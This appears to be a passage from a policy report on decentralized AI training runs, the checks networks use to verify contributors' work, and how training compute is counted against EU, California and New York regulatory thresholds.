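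The next run, Pluralis-8B, was much larger and lasted 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a model with 8.6 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens with 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The company's website gives 532 billion tokens. Operators contributed 330 nodes and joined or rejoined 669 times. A contributor needed a GPU with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection. Pluralis excluded the most powerful data-center GPUs to show that the system did not need them. More than half of the nodes were RTX 4090s or 5090s, which are top-end gaming cards.

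Pluralis admitted about 60 contributors at a time. It turned away 99.98% of requests to join, mostly because the run was full. That rate overstates demand, because the 3.3 million requests came from only 612 internet addresses, whose software retried automatically. About a third of the addresses eventually got in, after a median wait of nearly six hours.

Pluralis did a large part of the work. It trained the model alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. After that, it ran all 24 machines in the first and last of the seven stages, plus 4 in each of the five middle stages. Contributors supplied the remaining machines in the middle stages. Based on the computing power the paper lists for each stage, Pluralis's machines in the first and last stages provided about 504 trillion FLOP/s each. If its other 20 machines were of the same type, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the run's computing power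 and contributors about 44%. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the updates, and a Pluralis server controlled who could join and which stage they served. Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized", although decentralization is their long-term goal.

Outside accounts have been less accurate. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, describes the run as using thousands of GPUs, entirely outside any corporate data center. Neither claim fits the run, which had 330 contributor nodes and relied on cloud machines that Pluralis used for the outer stages.

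GPUs were busy 54% of the time overall, and about 45% in the middle stages, where the contributors were. The run processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s with the same theoretical computing power would have. When a large group of contributors left at once, around step 40,000, the loss rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. Unlike Prime Intellect, Pluralis didn't have to go back to a checkpoint.

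To judge quality, the team trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster with the same data and compression. The reference model's loss was slightly lower throughout, but the team stopped training it after 27,000 steps. This is a better controlled comparison than any other public run offers. Because both models used compression, the test measures the harm from unreliable machines but not any harm from compression. Pluralis also stopped the public run early, at 60,000 steps. It had set the learning rate to decline over 154,900 steps, enough for 1.3 trillion tokens.

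The company's latest run, Pluralis-13B, followed in September 2026. Pluralis calls it a systems test, mainly of a new arrangement where operators pass results directly to one another instead of through central coordinating machines. The run trained on 62.4 billion tokens, which works out to about 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP if "13B" means 13 billion parameters.

### Claims above 100 billion parameters

Two companies claim larger models than Covenant-72B. 0G's *DiLoCoX*, a 2026 blog post, complains that news reports about Covenant-72B overlooked a 107-billion-parameter model that 0G had trained nine months earlier. Details in the same post are reasons not to count that model. The run, which 0G calls a proof of concept, lasted 4,000 steps on WikiText-103, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. 0G used software to slow the connections between the 20 servers to 1 gigabit per second, rather than connecting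 them over the internet. The company hasn't released the model and says it is training it again with more data and open participation.

0G's main result is a training speed of 3,728 tokens per second, 357 times that of ordinary training over the same slow connections. Ordinary training ran at only about 10 tokens per second there, so nobody would use it. Even at 0G's speed, training a model of this size on the customary 20 tokens per parameter would take 18 years. The loss was also 7.7% higher than with ordinary training, which corresponds to a perplexity of 67 instead of 49. Both are far too high for a useful model.

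Orion-100B, from the startup Macrocosmos, ran over real connections. Its 100 billion parameters were split into 16 stages, with three copies of each, on 48 A100s in five US data centers. According to Cruz, the machines were computing 82% of the time, and while computing they trained about 65% as fast as they would have in a single data center. Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion tokens, about 0.05% of what a model that size would normally need. The run used 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a ninetieth of INTELLECT-1's total. Because Macrocosmos rented and controlled every machine, Orion-100B is closer to multi-site training than to decentralized training.

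Cruz presents the run as a test of viability and plans to admit outsiders later. When the company opened a 15-billion-parameter run to anyone in June 2025, overload and deliberate attacks brought the system down almost immediately.

### Who controlled each run

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Who chose the design | Who chose the data | Who chose the participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
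| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion, 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect | Prime Intellect, from 30 providers |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | not comparable | Alibaba (base model), Prime Intellect (further training) | Prime Intellect, for the further training | Anyone could generate attempts; Prime Intellect's training nodes made the updates |
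| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion, 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Nous Research | Nous Research | Approved operators only |
| Covenant-72B (2025–26) | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Covenant AI | Covenant AI | Anyone could join; validators picked up to 20 per round |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion, 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Pluralis | Pluralis | Anyone with suitable hardware, up to a cap that Pluralis set |
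| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion, 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | Macrocosmos | Macrocosmos | Macrocosmos rented all machines |

"Permissionless" describes only the last column. In every run, a company chose the model's design and the training data before the operators joined, and no operator had a vote on either. The coordinator therefore knew the parameter count and had a target for the number of tokens, but it did not always know exactly how many tokens the operators processed. Covenant AI had to estimate this because operators sent only their pseudo-gradients and could speed up their software without telling anyone.

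Two of the six runs, Consilience and Covenant-72B, exceed the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the European Commission's guidelines. None comes near the higher thresholds. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much compute to reach 10^25 FLOP and 210 times as much to reach 10^26.

### How fast the runs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for frontier training runs recently grew about 5-fold a year. In December 2025, the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralized ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, in mid-2031. The Fair Observer article uses the same estimate to argue that the gap will close, but omits Epoch AI's conclusion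 that this is unlikely before 2030.

The most recent runs have grown more slowly than 20-fold a year. INTELLECT-1 finished in November 2024, and the paper on Covenant-72B appeared 16 months later. In that time the record rose 8-fold, or just under 5-fold a year. At 20-fold a year, it would have risen more than 50-fold. The later runs by Pluralis and Macrocosmos were all smaller than INTELLECT-1. If Covenant-72B is still the record in October 2026, growth since INTELLECT-1 has been about 3-fold a year. Because so few records exist, a single large run could change this trend. For now, the gap with the frontier appears to be widening. If the frontier has kept growing 5-fold a year, the gap has gone from about 1,000-fold to about 3,500-fold.

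The choice of growth rate makes a big difference to when a decentralized run would reach the legal thresholds. The dates below start from Covenant-72B in March 2026:

| Growth per year | Reaches 10^25 FLOP | Reaches 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold (Epoch AI's trend since 2020) | spring 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 5-fold (INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B) | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 3-fold (if the record still stands) | end of 2028 | early 2031 |

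Even at the slowest of these rates, a decentralized run would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP within three years. Frontier runs already use far more compute than that, so decentralized runs could cross the threshold long before they compete with the frontier.

### How large a network could become

Bandwidth is probably not the main limit. Epoch AI calculates that INTELLECT-1's developers could have used stronger compression to train a model 8 times as large over the same connections. Training it on proportionally more data would take 64 times as much compute. Sending updates in the background could allow another 4-fold increase. Epoch AI warns that nobody has tested all these methods together at scale, but Covenant-72B has already achieved part of the gain.

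Finding enough machines is harder. Epoch AI puts the throughput of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times less than that of a leading data center. That figure looks ten times too high, because a round of Covenant-72B with 20 participants processed 236 million tokens in 21 minutes, which is about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Epoch AI's projections also make more sense with the lower figure. It would put the network more than 3,000 times behind the data center, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take four years. Finishing that run in 100 days would require about 290 participants with eight B200s each, but researchers have tested SparseLoCo with at most 32 replicas.

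Larger runs also need more funding. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour, the computation behind Covenant-72B would cost about $1.6 million. At the same efficiency, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $35 million and 10^26 about $350 million. Sponsors who donated servers to a 42-day experiment may not support a run a thousand times as expensive, even though hardware gets cheaper and some owners have idle GPUs that cost them little to lend. Networks that pay in their own currency depend on its price, which can drop by 15% in a day, as TAO's did.

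Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to estimate how far such networks could grow:

- **Folding@home.** Volunteers lent their computers to this project to simulate how proteins move. At its peak, it reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. In 100 days, that would be enough for a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold but a fifth of California's.
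- **Bitcoin.** Its operators own about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center drawing roughly a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Folding@home and Bitcoin are both loose comparisons for decentralized training. Folding@home volunteers' computers ran separate simulations and didn't need to exchange gigabytes with one another every half hour. Bitcoin machines can't train models, so that comparison only shows how much people will invest when a network pays them reliably. Unlike Bitcoin, a training network must find someone who values the finished model enough to fund the payments, which is difficult if anyone can download it for free.

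Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralized runs could grow by another 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the current pace could last for 3 to 6 years. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first, because at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Growth would therefore have to slow sooner than Epoch AI suggests. The companies with the most compute are also unlikely to help, because they can afford data centers, which are more efficient.

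## How a network checks and records each contribution

Designers of a network that is open to anyone, and often pays for work, can't assume that operators do the work. Some operators have faulty hardware or fall behind the shared model. Others can earn more by doing less, for instance by copying another operator's update or generating text with a smaller model. An attacker may also want to damage the model. Repeating all the work would expose most of these problems, but it would at least double the computation, so designers have looked for checks that need less. The records from these checks are often the best evidence of who contributed what.

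### Scoring an update by its effect

Gauntlet, the system that selected updates for Covenant-72B, tests whether an update makes the model better. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how it works and report on an earlier run that trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A round goes as follows:

1. Every operator uploads its compressed update to its own cloud storage within a short time window. The access key is on the Bittensor blockchain, so everyone can read the file.
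2. A validator runs quick checks on many operators. It penalizes updates that are late, missing or in the wrong format. Operators also send a few of their model's parameters, which the validator uses to estimate how many steps their copy is away from its own. More than three steps counts as a failure.
3. The validator picks a few operators at random (five in the 1.2-billion-parameter run) and tries out each one's update separately. It measures the model's loss on random text before and after.
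4. It repeats the measurement on text that it had assigned to that operator for the round.
5. It combines the results into a score, which determines the operator's pay. The network averages the updates of the 15 operators with the highest scores.

Suppose operator A's update lowers the loss by 0.004 on random text and by 0.008 on A's assigned text. The larger gain suggests that A trained on its assigned text, so the validator records +1. If B submits a copy of A's update, the copy lowers the loss on B's assigned text about as much as on random text. B therefore gets +1 in some rounds and −1 in others, averaging near zero. The validator multiplies this average by a rating of how useful the operator's updates are, so B's score is also near zero. Each failed quick check cuts the average by a quarter.

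The gains on random text vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses only how operators rank by gain and updates their ratings much as a chess federation would. In a simulation with three operators, the one that processed twice as much data as normal rose in the ratings and the one that was three steps behind fell. Lidin and colleagues don't report how often a copier passes or an honest operator fails.

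A harmful update can get through before its sender's score drops. Each round had five full tests and 15 updates in the average, so at least ten of those updates had not been fully tested that round. The network limits the damage by scaling all updates to the same size, so that no operator can dominate the average. A change that affects only rare inputs would be harder to catch, since it might barely alter the loss on random text.

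About 31% of the updates that operators submitted to Covenant-72B went unused. Some were excluded by the cap on updates per round, and others were honest but had poor results, so the figure is not a cheating rate. *Covenant-72B* doesn't give separate figures for each reason.

### Fingerprinting generated text

In reinforcement learning, most machines attempt problems instead of computing model updates, and checking this work is much faster than doing it. A language model generates text one token at a time but can process all the tokens in an existing text at once. Prime Intellect used this difference to build TOPLOC, which can check text up to 100 times faster than an operator generates it.

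In the method described in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the operator's software finds the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer after every 32 tokens. It packs these values and their positions into a 258-byte fingerprint. Storing all the last-layer activations for 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes for a model with eight billion parameters. The validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the values with those in the fingerprint.

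Even honest results differ slightly, because GPUs round numbers differently. Rounding affects large values least, which is why the fingerprint uses them. The validator compares the approximate size of each value, its power of two, and accepts up to 38 mismatches. (It also limits the smaller differences among the values that do match.) The tests left a wide gap between honest and dishonest work:

| What the operator ran | Mismatches out of 128 |
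|---|---|
| The right model on different GPUs or with different software | at most 28 |
| The right model with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues therefore report no false positives and no false negatives. However, they chose the limits after analyzing results from these same experiments, so the results do not independently test those limits. The gap is wide enough to make TOPLOC a convincing check for large changes. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect, and that the margin is small when an operator rounds the model to 8 bits.

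In INTELLECT-2, making the fingerprints slowed text generation by only about 1%, according to Jaghouar and colleagues. Validators usually finished within a minute, partly because they checked only a random sample of each submission. Cryptographic proofs, which need no sampling or tolerance, are still far too slow. With one method, a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to prove and another 18 to check.

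An operator can exploit a known gap in TOPLOC by generating the text with a small model and then running the large model over it once to get valid fingerprints. Prime Intellect added a statistical test for this, based on the probability the large model assigns to each token. These probabilities are mostly high for text the large model generated, whereas text from a smaller model also contains a cluster of tokens with very low probabilities. The network also assigned the problems, so that operators couldn't pick easy ones, and rejected attempts that ended suspiciously early. An operator whose file failed a check faced a financial penalty and lost its place in the run. Jaghouar and colleagues don't say how many files failed.

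### Recomputing one disputed operation

Neither method establishes that an operator carried out a training program exactly as instructed. Verde, from the startup Gensyn, is meant to do that. The client gives the same job to at least two operators and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee with very little computing power can find out who is wrong. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, divide the search into these steps:

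1. During training, each operator saves checkpoints at intervals and calculates a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that changes if any number in the checkpoint changes.
2. The referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds the first difference. The operators rerun only the stretch of training just before it, with more frequent checkpoints, until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step.
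3. For that step, the operators send hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation. The referee looks for the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs don't.
4. The referee recomputes that one operation.

In a run of 8,000 steps with 20 checkpoints, the first comparison narrows the dispute to 400 steps, the second to 20 and the third to one. The operators rerun about 5% of the training. The final operation, such as one part of a matrix multiplication, takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

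The method works only if honest operators get identical results down to the last bit, and GPUs normally don't produce them. Because machines round numbers, the order of additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Gensyn wrote a software library that makes every GPU add in the same order, but training a one-billion-parameter model with it took around 60% longer.

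When two operators each run the work at 1.6 times the normal cost, the total is 3.2 times the cost of an unchecked run. If the same overhead applied to Covenant-72B, its $1.6 million of computation would have cost about $5 million. That is far less than cryptographic proofs, which Arun and colleagues estimate cost at least 10,000 times as much as the original computation, but it is expensive for a network that already struggles to compete with data centers. A client could save money by repeating only some of the work as an occasional audit.

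Verde needs no statistical threshold and guarantees the right result as long as at least one operator is honest. But if all the operators submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. The client therefore has to make sure the operators are not all the same person.

### Witnesses and duplicated work

Psyche, the network that Nous Research used for Consilience, runs a more modest system. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants, assigns training data at random and picks some operators as witnesses. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that witnesses report which operators' results reached them. If too few witnesses report, training pauses.

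Witnesses compress their reports into a Bloom filter, a row of zeros and ones. Suppose the row has ten positions, all starting at 0. When result A arrives, it sets positions 2, 5 and 9 to 1, and result B sets positions 1, 5 and 7. Result C would have set positions 3, 5 and 8, but position 3 is still 0, so C definitely hasn't arrived. Result D would have set positions 1, 2 and 9, which are all already 1, so D appears to have arrived even if it hasn't. Nous Research accepts such errors because the filters use few resources, but gives no figure for how often they occur.

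A witness report of this kind shows only that an operator delivered something, not that the operator trained properly. Nous Research calls a practical way to verify the work "still an open problem". Its approach is to give two operators the same data and compare their updates. Even honest updates differ slightly, because of rounding and small differences between the operators' copies of the model. If the limit on allowed differences is too strict, the network rejects honest work. If it is too loose, an attacker can push the model slightly in some direction at every step. How far an attacker could get this way is unknown, and Consilience was not a demanding test because only approved operators took part.

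### Proofs for outsiders

All these systems help a network decide quickly which work to use or pay for. An outsider, such as a regulator, may instead want to know how a developer trained a finished model. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, an early way to check this. The developer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier reruns parts of the process to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. Arun and colleagues explain that the verifier picks the parts where the parameters changed most. Honest training usually changes them slowly, so a large jump is suspicious.

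Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed checks for training transcripts, a fuller record that includes the data as well as the checkpoints. Their checks rely on memorization. A model fits text unusually well just after training on it, so a checkpoint saved right after batch 500 should have a lower loss on that batch than on similar text it hasn't seen. Gauntlet's validator uses the same effect when it compares assigned text with random text.

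Arun and colleagues consider both proof-of-learning and memorization checks narrow and without rigorous guarantees, perhaps suitable only for low-value tasks. They work on a competing method, but practical attacks that Congyu Fang and colleagues published in 2023 support their criticism. Those attacks targeted proof-of-learning, so they are weaker evidence against memorization checks.

Either kind of proof would be harder to produce for a decentralized run. In Covenant-72B, each update depended on the operator's AdamW records and its store of unsent changes, which normally stayed on the operator's machines, so a verifier with only the shared model, the data and the update couldn't repeat the calculation. Lidin and colleagues add that proof-of-learning doesn't allow for an operator who departs from the instructions and does better, for example by processing extra data. Gauntlet is designed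 to reward such improvements, which makes the operator's actual computation harder to reconstruct.

### Compute and identity in the records

The records differ in how much they reveal about compute:

| Method | What the record contains | What it implies about compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet | Scores for each operator | A rough order, since operators who process more data tend to score higher |
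| TOPLOC | Text with matching fingerprints | At least 2 FLOP per parameter for each token |
| Verde | The agreed result of a known program | The program's FLOP, for each operator that ran it |
| Psyche's witnesses | Whose results arrived | The compute for the assigned data, if operators really processed it |
| Training transcript | Data and checkpoints | 6 × N × D, if the transcript is genuine |

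An outsider who can check TOPLOC fingerprints can estimate the minimum compute used by adding up the attempts. Each attempt of 10,000 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model takes at least 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP. An operator who wrote the text with a smaller model would still have had to run the large one over every token to produce the fingerprints, so the substitution would make the training data worse but would not lower the minimum.

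Gauntlet's scores can't be converted into FLOP, because a score can rise with better settings as well as with more computation. Lidin and colleagues could only estimate that their model had trained on 100 to 200 billion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10^20 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. If a much larger run had a similar range, such as 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, it would be unclear whether the model had crossed the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Estimates can also miss the computation behind unused updates. If every operator that submitted an update to Covenant-72B did a full share of training, the network performed about 44% more computation than went into the updates it used.

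Identity is no easier to establish. A blockchain address shows that messages came from someone with the same secret key, but it doesn't reveal that person's legal name. *Covenant-72B* counts at least 70 participants by their identification numbers on the blockchain. It calls this a lower bound because a number can change owners, but one owner can also hold several numbers, so the true count could be lower. Gauntlet discourages holding several numbers by squaring scores before calculating pay. An operator whose score is twice as far above the lowest one earns four times as much, so it usually makes sense for operators to put all their GPUs behind a single address, though they can still split them among several.

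Companies involved in a run may know more than the public record shows. Covenant-72B's operators kept their updates in Cloudflare storage, so Cloudflare may have their customer details. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's central server received each machine's hardware details and internet address. The run's ledger listed its owner and contributors, but only by ledger address. Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully peer-to-peer network might have no obvious point of accountability. INTELLECT-2 had one, and so did Gauntlet's 1.2-billion-parameter run, where the validator with the largest financial deposit supplied the official list of updates to use.

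Outsiders can learn more from a public ledger than a private laboratory usually discloses. Anyone can look up the scores that determined each address's pay in Covenant-72B, while OpenAI hasn't published how far apart the data centers for GPT-4.5 were. A blockchain makes entries hard to change, but it can't ensure that they were true when recorded. The evidence needed to check an entry may also disappear. Covenant-72B's updates were in the operators' own storage accounts. The servers that distributed INTELLECT-2 kept only the last five versions of the model, and an outsider would need the exact version that produced an old attempt to recheck it.

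## How to add up the compute behind one model

Compute thresholds apply to a whole model, so someone has to combine the scattered records of a decentralized run into one total. The annex to the EU's July 2025 guidelines describes two methods, one based on the model's design and the other on the chips used to train it. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. A company with its own cluster can use one method to check the other. For Covenant-72B, the largest public decentralized run, the two estimates can differ by more than a factor of two, because nobody has published how much of their chips' capacity the operators used.

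### Counting from the design

The architecture-based method multiplies the number of full passes through the model (each a forward and a backward pass) by the number of operations in each. For a large dense language model, this equals 6 × parameters × tokens. A token counts every time the model trains on it. One of the Commission's reference models trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of 10 trillion tokens.

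*Covenant-72B* gives 72.7 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72.7 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Covenant-72B trained on short passages of 2,048 tokens, so this work adds only about 2%. Fine-tuning the chat version on 14.8 billion tokens adds another 1.3%.

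The token count is the weakest input. In each round, an operator was supposed to take 30 steps of 192 passages each, or 11.8 million tokens. With an average of 16.9 contributing operators over 6,190 rounds, that comes to 1.23 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, 12% more than the reported figure implies. Some operators may have completed fewer than 30 steps, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Either total would fall within the Commission's 30% margin.

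That margin matters more near a threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based method uses a different formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H their peak speed in FLOP/s, and U the share of that peak they reached. If the chips differ, H is a weighted average. If the number of chips changes, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. This is easy for a company that expands its cluster twice during a run, but in Pluralis-8B, nodes joined or rejoined 669 times, so the coordinator would need software to keep count of the chips.

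For Covenant-72B, the inputs are:

- **Chips.** 16.9 operators with eight B200s each make about 135. This is a minimum, because some operators brought more.
- **Time.** 6,190 rounds of 20 minutes make 7.4 million seconds, or 86 days.
- **Peak speed.** Nvidia rates a B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic.
- **Utilization.** Covenant AI hasn't published this.

The first three factors multiply to 2.26 × 10^24 FLOP. In its examples, the Commission assumes 50% utilization, which would give 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP here, more than twice the architecture-based total. The two methods agree only if utilization was about 21%.

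A figure that low is plausible because every operator had the same 20-minute window, and one who finished 30 steps before it closed may have had to wait for the round to end. The paper reports a "compute utilization" of 94.5%, but that is the share of time operators spent computing rather than exchanging updates. Using 94.5% as U would give about four and a half times the architecture-based total.

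The architecture-based figure is better here because it doesn't depend on the operators' hardware. The hardware-based method is still useful to people who can see the chips but not the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies practice "compute accounting", which means estimating how much compute each customer uses. A customer's total is an upper limit on the compute used for any single job, even if the cloud company doesn't know what the job is. In a decentralized run, though, it limits only one operator's share of the compute, not the model's total.

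### Whole models and individual shares

Training Covenant-72B took nearly five times the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. Each round used updates from at most 20 operators. If 20 operators had split the run equally, each would have performed 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. An operator would have had to supply more than a fifth of the run's compute to pass the threshold alone.

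Thresholds that apply to a whole model, rather than to each operator's share, prevent a coordinator from staying below them by recruiting more operators. The Commission's guidelines also support adding up the shares. When a provider creates a model by averaging or merging parameters, the Commission counts the compute behind all the parameters that went into it. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo do something very close to averaging at the end of every round.

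### What the rules count

Article 51(2) of the AI Act refers to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training measured in floating point operations". Recital 111, which explains the provision, extends this total to computation used in activities meant to improve the model before deployment, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

The Commission applies this broad definition only to the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, including at the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", so one run can have two correct totals under the guidelines.

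California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Because the law counts integer operations, a developer couldn't get below the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. The EU text mentions only floating-point operations, and the Commission counts a 32-bit operation the same as an 8-bit one.

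New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only for models whose compute cost more than $100 million. It had a separate rule for cheaper models distilled from one of these, meaning trained on its outputs. Lawmakers have since amended the act, so the final counting rule may differ.

None of these texts discusses decentralized runs. The fullest proposal for a common standard is by Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They want developers to count everything they spend on a project, with exceptions for free, openly available resources and for work that only reduces risks to society. The table compares their approach with the two sets of official rules:

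| Item | EU guidelines (10^25 threshold) | SB 53 | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Not mentioned | Count |
| Failed experiments | Leave out if they only taught the developers something | Not mentioned | Count a project's discarded branches |
| Another model used as a teacher (distillation) | Leave out the teacher's training | Not mentioned | Count, unless the teacher was openly available |
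| An existing model used as a starting point | Count | Probably count | Leave out if openly available |
| Safety tests | Leave out | Not mentioned | Leave out if they don't also improve the model |

### Unused, repeated and failed work

The updates left out of Covenant-72B took another 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP if their senders each did a full share of training, which brings the total to 6.9 × 10^23. Counting them doesn't change Covenant-72B's legal status, but it could change that of a larger run. If the updates used in a run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, adding unused updates in the same proportion would bring the total to 1.15 × 10^25.

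Under the Commission's narrow definition, unused updates don't count because they never changed the model. The broad definition is less clear, because it covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests leaving unused updates out. But the Commission also gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those 10. Gauntlet also picks the best updates from a larger group, so the same reasoning could apply. It would be odd to count a rejected sample but not a rejected update, at least when the operator did honest work and the update ranked too low.

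SparseLoCo makes the distinction even harder to draw because, when the network rejects what an operator sent, the operator still stores the unsent part of that round's work, which can reach the model later. The same issue arises when the coordinator discards a late update.

Work repeated as a check is easier to classify. When two operators do the same job under Verde, the second result adds nothing to the model, so the repeated job resembles the "purely diagnostic processes" that the Commission leaves out. The Commission also excludes activations that a machine recalculates to save memory. A hardware-based estimate would include both, so whoever makes it has to subtract them. Casper and colleagues oppose leaving out recomputation because every exclusion gives developers another way to make a project look smaller.

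Failed runs are similar. Before its main INTELLECT-2 run, Prime Intellect did an experimental run with shorter answers. If the experiment only taught the team how to train the model, the Commission would leave it out, while Casper and colleagues would count it as part of the project. Neither discusses a run that returns to an earlier checkpoint, as INTELLECT-1 did. The updates made after that checkpoint are no longer in the model, so at least the narrow definition should exclude them.

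### Attempts in reinforcement learning

The amount of compute counted for INTELLECT-2 can depend heavily on the choice of definition. Jaghouar and colleagues report that machines generating attempts at problems used 4.5 times as much compute as those updating the model (elsewhere they say about four times). If the Commission's narrow definition covers only the updates, it counts about 18% of the compute Prime Intellect's network used. The broad definition treats the attempts as synthetic data and counts all of the network's compute, including what was used for attempts that the network threw away because they were outdated or taught the model nothing.

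However, the Commission excludes compute for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Read literally, this may create a loophole, since a coordinator could publish all the attempts and leave most of the run out of the count. The Commission's reason hardly applies to a coordinator that generated the data and knows where it came from. Casper and colleagues propose closing such gaps by requiring developers to count resources they released themselves shortly before starting a project, for example within the previous six months.

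The 4.5 figure may reflect the capacity of the chips rather than the operations they performed. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes 6. For generation to use 4.5 times as much compute as training, the network would have to generate 13.5 tokens for every one it trained on, and so discard over 90% of them. Prime Intellect did filter heavily, but the figure could also come from measuring GPU time. Epoch AI points out that moving data in and out of memory slows down text generation, so it takes more GPU time than its FLOP would suggest. Multiplying GPU time by peak speed would therefore overstate the compute used for generation. A regulator comparing two reinforcement learning runs would need to know whether each developer counted operations or estimated them from GPU time.

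### Inherited compute

INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which started from a model in the Qwen 2.5 family. Alibaba reports training that family on 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, that takes about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, before counting any of Prime Intellect's own training.

Jaghouar and colleagues don't give a total for their own run, but their description allows a rough estimate. The experiments lasted two weeks. Each round of training used 4,096 attempts and took about 22 minutes. If the attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, the longest length the team asked for, the updates took around 7 × 10^21 FLOP. Adding 4.5 times as much for generating the attempts brings the total to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1% of the inherited amount.

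When a developer starts from an existing model's parameters, the Commission counts the compute used to train them, so INTELLECT-2, which started from QwQ-32B, has a cumulative total of about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would exclude QwQ-32B's compute because that model was openly available, which leaves 4 × 10^22 FLOP, almost 90 times less.

SB 53 is probably closer to the Commission's approach. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* interprets the law as adding the compute from initial training to that from later fine-tuning and modifications. This gives the model's total compute but doesn't determine whether someone who made a small modification is responsible for all of it. The EU has a separate rule for that: someone who modifies a model usually becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

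Casper and colleagues leave out open models because their records are often unreliable and because anyone can already use them without effort. That makes sense if the aim is to measure what a developer added, but a count that excludes 99% of a model's compute doesn't indicate how capable the model is. Casper and colleagues recognize part of this problem and suggest that regulators may want special rules for developers who build on a model that has already crossed a threshold.

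Merged models raise the same question. In FlexOlmo, the shared public model took about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and each added expert took at most a tenth of that. Counting the public model once, a merged model with seven experts totals less than 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. With 14 or more experts, the total could pass 10^23 FLOP, even though the person merging them trained nothing. To calculate the total, that person would need compute figures from every data holder, but the guidelines don't require data holders to supply them merely because someone else wants to merge their experts.

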